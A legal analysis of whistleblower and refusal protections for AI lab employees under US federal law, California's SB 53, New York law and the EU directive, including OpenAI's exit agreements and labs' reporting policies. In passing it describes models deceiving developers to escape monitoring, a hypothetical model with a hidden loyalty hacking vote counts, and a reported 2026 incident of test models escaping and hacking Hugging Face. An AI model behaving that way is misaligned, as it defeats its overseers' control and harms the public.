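Some civilians have more explicit rules about refusing. Federal law (5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D)) forbids officials to punish a civil servant for refusing an order that would require him to violate a law, rule or regulation. Congress added the words "rule, or regulation" in 2017, after a federal appeals court held in 2016 that "law" meant only a statute. The court had denied protection to Timothy Rainey, a State Department employee who refused to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor because he thought the order broke procurement regulations.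 The provision is no wider than California's section 1102.5(c), but it applies to civil servants in every state. Like the California section, it does not protect someone who refuses to work on a lawful but dangerous project. A civil servant can report such a project with some protection, because federal whistleblower law generally covers people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public, as CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, notes.

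Lawyers have a duty much closer to the soldier's. Under Rule 5.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must follow the profession's rules even when a superior directs otherwise. A junior lawyer is excused only if she followed a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty". For example, she may help withhold a document from the other side in a lawsuit if her supervisor decides, on a fair reading of the law, that the company can do so, but if he tells her to shred it, she must refuse or risk losing her licence. This is stricter than the military rule, because the supervisor's decision must be reasonable and not just free of obvious illegality. It also gives a junior lawyer a good reason to ask for a decision before she acts.

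A professional duty does not always come with legal protection for the employee who follows it. Roger Balla was an in-house lawyer at Gambro, a company that sold dialysis equipment. He told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of machines he considered dangerous, and the company fired him. In 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let him sue. It reasoned that the public needed no extra safeguard, because a lawyer's professional duties already required him to act when lives were at risk. In 1994 California's highest court allowed some in-house lawyers to bring such claims. The Illinois decision should worry anyone who wants to give AI engineers a professional duty to refuse, because the judges treated the duty itself as a reason to withhold protection.

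The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private employees who act together, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer had violated the Act by firing seven machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. The justices did not ask whether leaving had been reasonable. To be protected under the Act, a group of engineers would not need to identify a law that their employer was breaking.

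But the protest has to concern the workers' own pay or conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were worried about the patients rather than themselves. Engineers who object to what a model may do to the public would face the same difficulty, although they could add any honest complaint about their own workload or safety. They would also generally have to stop work altogether, since the act does not protect employees who do most of their job but refuse the tasks they dislike. An employer may not fire lawful strikers, but it may hire permanent replacements if the strike is over conditions rather than a breach of labour law.

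The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people with authority to do such things as hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, if they use independent judgment in doing so. A job title does not determine whether someone is a supervisor. A senior researcher who only advises a team may have the act's protection, but one who decides who works on what could well be a supervisor, and the lab could then fire her for joining the walkout.

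## What may an AI lab employee disclose despite a confidentiality agreement?

An engineer can refuse an instruction, or walk out over it with her colleagues, without telling anyone outside the lab what it was. If she does tell someone, the lab may be able to sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, disclosing a trade secret, or both. The law makes exceptions, but most protect only reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or lawyers.

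### What the lab can do if she talks

A typical confidentiality agreement covers almost everything an employee learns at work that the lab has not published, and it continues after she leaves. If she breaks it, the lab can claim damages and ask a court to order her to stop. A judge can fine or jail her for ignoring the order.

Trade-secret law gives the lab stronger remedies. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court. According to PolicyRisk's *§1836 Civil Proceedings*, the court can forbid further disclosure and award damages based on the owner's losses and any unfair gains, or on a reasonable royalty instead. If the violation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice those damages. Wanting to warn the public is not a defence in itself, though it might persuade a judge that the employee did not act maliciously.

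The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, part of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, makes some disclosures a crime. A person can go to prison for up to 10 years for passing on a trade secret if she intends to benefit someone other than its owner economically and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. The maximum is 15 years and a $5 million fine if she intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for taking files about the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese companies. An engineer who gives test results to a newspaper probably lacks the intent required for the 10-year offence, because she does not mean anyone to profit from them, but the lab's civil claim against her does not require that intent.

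Much safety information could count as a trade secret, not just training methods. Evaluation results can reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the lab tested it. Even a record of failed experiments may save a competitor months of work. A report on an AI agent that broke out of its test environment might describe the lab's security systems.

The lab's trade secret claim is weaker for a bare conclusion, such as the fact that a model failed a safety test and managers released it anyway. A competitor could do little with that fact, so keeping it secret may have no economic value and would mostly spare the lab embarrassment. But the confidentiality agreement would probably cover it, since a contract can protect information that has no commercial value.

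### The immunity for reporting lawbreaking

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects some whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). The immunity applies to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. For example, it could cover an engineer who confidentially reports to a government official her suspicion that her lab is breaking the law by selling a model with a hidden loyalty while assuring customers that it serves only them.

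The employee must make the disclosure in confidence. She could send the training logs privately to a prosecutor, but she could not post them online, even in a post addressed to the Justice Department.

The employee must make the disclosure to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney. She can reach the official "directly or indirectly", so she can probably use an intermediary, although the statute does not specify the limits. A lawyer is often the better choice, because the employee can ask whether the lab has broken any law before accusing it.

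The employee must disclose the information "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She does not have to prove that the lab committed fraud, so this rule is less strict than California's protection for refusing an instruction. But she could lose the immunity if she had mixed motives. If she also used the logs to negotiate a larger severance payment, the lab would argue that the immunity did not apply.

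The immunity also covers documents that she files in court under seal. If the lab fires her for reporting a suspected violation and she sues, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she keeps it out of public filings. The U.S. Code extends these protections to contractors and consultants, and requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

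The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, however serious the crime the engineer reveals, or to most outside experts who could tell her whether her fears are justified. Anthropic lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit, among the organisations that have tested its models. Of the three, only the American centre is staffed by federal officials. In 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had allegedly shared information with an outside safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

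The biggest gap in the immunity is for dangers that break no law. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but no rule forbids its release, the engineer has no violation to report, and the immunity would not cover even a confidential memo to a federal official. Her lawyer might find a legal duty that the release would breach, such as the duty in California's frontier AI law to follow a published safety framework, but that is an indirect way to report a possible catastrophe.

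The immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so the lab may still accuse her of breach of contract for the same disclosure. It also does not excuse unlawful access. She may hand over files that she can open in her ordinary work, but she may not break into her manager's account to get others.

### Does the immunity stop a lawsuit?

The disability insurer Unum sued its employee Timothy Loftus after he took company documents out of the office and gave them to his lawyer. Loftus asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade-secret claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act's new whistleblower immunity. Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) reports that the judge refused in December 2016 because a defendant has to present evidence that the immunity applies. The court also ordered Loftus to return the documents.

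CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) argues that the judge misread the statute. Congress wanted to spare whistleblowers the cost and strain of defending a trade-secret case, but they still bear both if they must prove their immunity at trial.

An employee, Wendy Christian, did win early in 2018. She had sued her former employer, the drug company Lannett, for discrimination, and Lannett responded with a trade-secret claim over documents that she had kept and passed to her lawyer. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed that claim. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) attributes the different outcomes for Christian and Loftus to who sued first. A judge who is asked to dismiss a claim must normally accept the plaintiff's account of the facts. Unum's account left out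 anything that would have helped Loftus, and he had not filed a case that the documents could support, whereas Christian's lawsuit was already before the judge. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* points out that Lannett had also weakened its position by treating Christian's compliance with a court's disclosure order as theft.

An employee who has already filed a complaint with an agency is therefore in a better position than one who has only collected documents, but the employer may still sue. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* describes how a manager, Young, gave documents to his lawyer for a whistleblower suit against his employer, Argos. The government investigated but declined to take up the case, and Young dropped it in 2016. Argos dismissed him around then, and he joined a competitor. Two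 years later Argos sued him for taking trade secrets, and he had to argue that he was immune. The immunity would not cover anything he gave the competitor.

The critics of the Massachusetts ruling are right about what Congress intended, but a judge cannot dismiss a case on facts that nobody has yet presented. An early hearing on immunity alone would solve much of the problem. Until courts hold such hearings routinely, a lab can make an employee spend a lot of money defending herself even when she is certain to win.

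### Agreements that companies may not enforce

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. Since 2011, its Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

A company can break the SEC's whistleblower rule even if its agreement stops no one from reporting. In 2015 the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which the warning had stopped a report. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up any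 whistleblower reward. These rewards can reach 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects in a successful case, so giving them up removes a strong reason to report.

The rule helps an AI lab employee only if the danger relates to investors. If the lab told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, the employee could report this to the SEC despite any confidentiality agreement she had signed. She would have a much weaker case if the lab had told investors nothing about the test.

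Courts can also refuse to enforce an agreement that conflicts with public policy. The Restatement of Agency, which sets out an employee's duty to obey, allows her to tell the police that her employer is committing a crime, and to warn a private person whom the employer's illegal conduct will harm. In a case decided by a federal appeals court in 1972, the owners of an oil well had hired a firm to survey it and keep the results secret. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and the firm told the neighbour. The court would not let the owners use the contract to hide what they were doing. California goes further by statute, banning many contracts that would block reports of lawbreaking to the authorities.

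Judges are much less sympathetic to employees who copy files indiscriminately. Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a General Dynamics company, copied almost eleven gigabytes of files because she suspected fraud against the government. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a judgment against her for breaching her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether public policy creates an exception to such agreements for whistleblowers, but said that an exception would not cover such indiscriminate copying. An AI lab engineer who takes only the two test reports that show a violation has a far better chance of protection than one who downloads the whole evaluation database.

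The answers in the table apply if the engineer got the material through her normal work and the unpublished results and logs are trade secrets.

| Disclosure | Trade-secret claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs to her lawyer, to find out whether the lab committed fraud | Immune | Probably fails as contrary to public policy |
| Test results to the SEC, showing that the lab misled investors | Immune | Rule 21F-17 forbids the lab to enforce the agreement |
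| The same test results to a journalist | Not immune | Probably succeeds |
| Test results to a federal official, showing a danger that breaks no law | Not immune | Uncertain |
| Public criticism that reveals nothing confidential | No secret disclosed | Possible only if she signed a non-disparagement clause |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such a clause. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper obtained the agreement and described it in two articles, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes. The agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed.

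The company enforced this through equity that people had already earned. A letter to departing staff said they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, which for many were worth millions of dollars. To be binding, a promise not to criticise an employer normally needs something new in return, such as severance pay, and letting someone keep her own property probably would not be enough. But few people would risk most of their savings to test that in court.

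Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that the equity he expected to lose by refusing was 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He remained free to criticise OpenAI, but his ordinary confidentiality agreement still applied.

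Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Piper then found Altman's signature on documents that gave OpenAI's holding company broad power over employees' equity. Jason Kwon, another senior executive, had signed the letter about the 60 days.

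Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Fallout* quotes a sceptic who doubted that everyone had been told. This was hard to check, because anyone still bound by the old agreement could not say so.

The threat to cancel vested equity kept the people who signed quiet, whether or not a court would have upheld it. OpenAI says it never cancelled any equity, and apparently it did not need to. A legal limit on confidentiality agreements therefore does little good if employees do not know about it or cannot afford to rely on it.

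According to Longterm Wiki, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards. Monolith had paid a penalty the year before for requiring the same waiver.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 signatories of "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter on the limits of whistleblower law. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two were current or former Google DeepMind staff, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. Some signed anonymously because they feared retaliation.

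The letter asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and to let staff criticise the company openly as long as they protected its trade secrets. It also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Its most ambitious request was that labs not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

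These requests would fill the main gaps in the 1833(b) immunity, because they cover dangers that break no law and allow disclosure to independent experts and, as a last resort, the public. Public disclosure is the hardest for a lab to accept, because an employee could sincerely misjudge a risk and publish details that help a competitor or a criminal, and nobody could take them back. A confidential channel to independent experts would avoid most of this danger, provided the experts could pass a serious warning to someone with the power to act.

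### What the labs promise in 2026

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and a much longer one in January 2026. Under the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff may report concerns to outside authorities, including Congress and the SEC, without telling the company first. The policy forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith or who refuse to take part in misconduct. It also treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, so an employee can report a dangerous model without identifying a law it breaks.

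When an employee reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but the report does not lead to a formal investigation. If the right people knowingly accepted the risk, the process may end with that check.

OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. An appendix on the European Union acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An OpenAI engineer in the EU may therefore be able to go to a newspaper in circumstances where a colleague in San Francisco could not.

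The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any leading lab. But in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI doubts that employees could enforce the policy's promises in court, because at-will contracts usually preserve management's freedom to dismiss people. It also cites research in which over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure is a good reason to see a lawyer before using a company hotline, although it does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, since most people probably complain to their employer first.

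In 2024 one of Anthropic's founders admitted that some of the company's earlier non-disparagement agreements had been unclear, and said it would not use them against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, now rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising such concerns publicly. Anyone who signs a non-disparagement clause with Anthropic may disclose that it exists. These commitments address the worst features of OpenAI's old agreement, but they do not release anyone from a duty to protect confidential information.

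Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of the framework anonymously, and the company promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the published reporting policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of that framework. The policy's protection therefore depends on what the framework requires. Since February 2026, the framework has described many of Anthropic's safety plans as public goals rather than hard commitments, so an employee who sees the company miss one of these goals may have no breach to report.

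According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies as of January 2026. The Information reported that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish these policies in 2025, one company, which the report did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Someone considering a job at one of these three labs cannot compare its policy with OpenAI's or Anthropic's before signing a confidentiality agreement.

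## What do California's frontier AI law and the rules in New York and Europe protect?

Some of the labs' safety promises are now legally binding. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since 1 January 2026 it has required the largest labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code to protect employees who report dangers. New York and the European Union rely on whistleblower laws that cover every industry.

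### Which companies and employees are covered?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars all of them from retaliating against staff for the reports it protects. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish a framework or run an anonymous reporting channel.

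Outsiders cannot always tell which labs meet these tests, because few labs publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers and OpenAI as the only large one. The list is probably longer by now. Anthropic, for example, supported the bill on the understanding that it would govern Anthropic's own systems.

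Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects every employee of these companies who reports lawbreaking, including a violation of SB 53, and the new law leaves that section in place. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, a theft of model weights that causes injury or property damage, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone who tests whether models can help make biological weapons is surely covered, but an engineer who writes training code may not be. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include everyone who works on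 information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team.

The law requires a lab to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing at least once a year. If a lab chooses written notices, an engineer who never receives one can infer that the lab does not regard her as covered, although a judge might decide that she is.

Contractors have neither level of protection, unless a court decides they are really employees. This omission is serious because labs often use contractors to evaluate models and attack them in search of weaknesses.

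### When a lab breaks its own framework

Before 2026, a lab that ignored its own safety policy usually broke no law, so an employee who reported it had little protection. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that breaches its framework therefore violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the breach with reasonable cause.

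Suppose a lab's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for biological risks before release, but managers skip the tests to meet a deadline. A recruiter who learns of this from emails could report it to the state's Attorney General, even if she isn't a covered employee and doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

Employees can report violations of several other duties in the same way. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a lab publicly describes a model as safe after it failed its tests, an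 employee can now report this to the authorities, but not to the press.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a large developer, but employees benefit mainly from the breach being illegal.

The law's weakness is that each lab writes its own framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the lab assesses dangerous capabilities and how it manages risks from its own internal use of models, but it sets no standard for any of them. A lab can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. If a lab replaces commitments with goals, as Anthropic did in February 2026, its staff have fewer violations to report.

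### When nobody has broken a law

A covered employee can go further and report that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

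- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee may make this report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress. The law does not protect a disclosure to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent.

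Critics also object to the threshold of 50 casualties. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently does not qualify, whereas New York protects reports of a danger to a single person. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball to show how much damage a model would do.

That complaint is partly right. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she is protected even if she is wrong about the number of deaths. But she still has to consider the number, and a cautious person who is unsure whether an accident would kill 20 people or 200 may keep quiet. Covered employees can report a risk before anyone is hurt, so the newspaper went too far in reporting that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident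 do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

If the lab has broken no law, the Attorney General has no obvious power to intervene after receiving such a report, but he can pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so the lab cannot rely on her confidentiality agreement. But if she sends the Attorney General secret test results about a danger that breaks no law, the lab could try to sue her under federal trade-secret law, because the federal immunity from such claims covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. She would argue that the lawsuit was illegal retaliation. A lawyer might advise her to look for a breach of the framework first,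 because the immunity is much more likely to cover a report of a suspected violation.

### The anonymous channel

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report, so an executive can no longer keep a complaint from the board just by not passing it on.

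LawAI identifies two risks for employees. First, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. If she has a sincere hunch but little evidence, she may use the channel properly and still have no claim under the new section if the lab identifies and fires her. Second, she may be easy to identify, because only a few people may know the facts in the report and the law does not expressly forbid a lab from looking for its author.

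### What happens if the lab retaliates?

Suppose a covered employee reports a dangerous model and the lab fires her three weeks later, citing missed deadlines. SB 53 applies the same contributing-factor test as section 1102.5, so she only has to show that her report played some part in the decision. An angry email from her manager might be enough, and the lab would then have to justify the dismissal. The missed deadlines would not justify it if colleagues had missed as many and kept their jobs.

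She can also ask a judge for an injunction, a court order that takes effect before the trial. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the law, and must consider whether her treatment would make other covered employees afraid to speak up. The order stays in force while the lab appeals. This could help her more than damages, since the lab may start selling a model within weeks, while a trial may take years.

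If the employee wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide for employers, says she can also recover damages. Luskin is less sure, because the new sections do not mention back pay or damages, and adds that the sections allow a lab to require private arbitration. The employee would still have California's older claim for wrongful dismissal, which can lead to punitive damages.

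The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 per violation for punishing a whistleblower, according to LawAI. The $1 million maximum applies to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but not to retaliation.

None of the new sections mentions refusal, so they do not protect a covered employee who refuses to approve a dangerous but lawful release. Section 1102.5 does protect her if the release would actually breach the framework. She might do better to report the danger and wait for the lab's response before deciding whether to refuse.

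### Would SB 53 cover a power grab?

The chief executive who wants a model with a hidden loyalty might plan to have it break into the computers that count votes. A cyberattack can be a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A chief executive who directs the attack is supervising it, so the attack would not qualify. LawAI reaches the same conclusion about any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs, however large. The weapons category has no such limit, so a covered employee could report that a terrorist might use the model to make nerve gas.

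The employee could also argue that the model falls into the category for models that evade control. If the lab sold the model to an army, the army would be its user, and a model that secretly obeyed somebody else would be evading the army's control. But she would still need reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and a rigged election may cause neither.

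Her position is worse if the federal government is behind the plan. The definition excludes risks from the government's lawful activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An illegal order from the President would not be lawful activity, but officials would probably have a legal opinion defending it, as they did for the strikes on drug boats, and an engineer would find it hard to judge whether that opinion was right.

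These gaps matter less once somebody breaks the law. Hacking a vote-counting system, for example, is a crime, and any employee may report it under section 1102.5. Employees who see preparations that are not yet illegal have the least protection.

The lab's framework may give her the best way to report them. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the lab protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders. If the framework promises that nobody can alter a model without a second person's approval, a chief executive who secretly has an engineer alter one without that approval is breaching it. Every employee could report the breach, whether or not anyone was likely to die. A board that feared misuse by executives could write this promise into the framework and apply it to the chief executive by name.

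### How the bill became narrower

Before writing SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which would have protected contractors and advisers as well as employees. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53 Unfinished Business* (2025), the experts noted that conduct can be risky and breach a company's policies without breaking any law, and they suggested protecting reports on a wider range of activities.

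On 2 September 2025, the bill still protected both employees and contractors, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Three days later, amendments removed contractors, limited the new whistleblower rights to covered employees, and exempted lawful federal activity. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a second analysis by the Legislature. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7.

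The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for these changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his staff declined to name anyone. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrower definition concerning. The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and allow reports of any safety hazard.

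Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that labs had a real interest in keeping their trade secrets. Business groups wanted the Legislature to drop the special whistleblower rules altogether. They argued that existing law protects reports of illegal acts because that makes it clear what an employee may report, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous.

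Gandhi's argument supports limiting who can receive reports, and the law already does this by protecting only reports to officials and to people inside the company. The argument does not justify leaving contractors unprotected, because a contractor who writes to the Attorney General in confidence reveals no more to competitors than an employee who does the same. The business groups' objection about vagueness is stronger, but dropping the special rules would have left nobody protected for reporting a looming catastrophe that broke no law.

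### The first year

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. California said the OpenAI hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that law, a lab generally has to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer.

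An OpenAI employee therefore could not have complained that the company had failed to report the hack to the state. But a covered employee could have argued that the escape revealed a catastrophic risk, since the model had evaded its developer's control. She would have needed reasonable cause to think that a later escape might cause a billion dollars in damage, which seems plausible for a model that can break into other companies by itself.

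On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislative session ended ten days later. One of the bills California enacted from that session creates a state-recognised system for auditing AI (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*). Amendments in September 2025 had removed auditing from SB 53.

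The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Attorney General's first annual report on whistleblowing disclosures by covered employees as due on 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymised totals, and a low total could mean either that labs are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to speak up. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of the companies that SB 53 covers.

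### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar rules in New York and Illinois, and *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) confirms that Illinois has enacted its own law.

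The RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, so New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law. That section protects reports on the same terms as refusals and covers many of the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. An employee may therefore report an activity that she reasonably believes endangers the public, even if it is legal. She does not have to work on safety, and the danger does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or come from a model acting alone. From January, staff will also be able to report breaches of the RAISE Act under section 740.

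An employee in New York may report to a supervisor or a public body, which the statute defines to include members of Congress. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, the public faces an imminent and serious danger, or she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence. In California, an employee could go straight to the Attorney General.

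Retaliation is also easier to prove in California than in New York, because New York's section 740 has no contributing-factor test that shifts the burden to the employer. A safety researcher with strong evidence of a huge danger may therefore be better off in California. Almost everyone else at a lab would have wider protection in New York, although courts there have sometimes dismissed dangers as speculative.

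### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers this important for AI because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in the industry.

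Unlike section 740, the directive does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law. But the AI Act makes it illegal for developers to ignore many dangers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce such risks, which include serious harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If a lab ignored the chance that its model could help somebody overthrow a government, an employee could report a suspected breach of that duty without having to estimate casualties.

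The table applies the three sets of rules to confidential reports to a suitable authority.

| What the employee reports | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large lab skipped a test its framework requires | Protected for every employee | Protected once the RAISE Act is in force | Protected if she reasonably believes it breaches the AI Act |
| A model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the lab has followed every rule | Protected for covered employees if the risk is large enough | Probably protected | Not protected |
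| Executives could use a model to seize power without bloodshed | Protected only if their plans break a law or the framework | Doubtful, unless their plans break a law | Protected if the lab has neglected a duty to reduce that risk |

An employee in the EU may report internally or go directly to the authorities. If she is then punished, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. She may sometimes go to the press as well, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own policy. One such case is when the authorities have not acted by the deadline, usually three months. A report or public disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets. Neither California nor New York offers AI staff anything similar.

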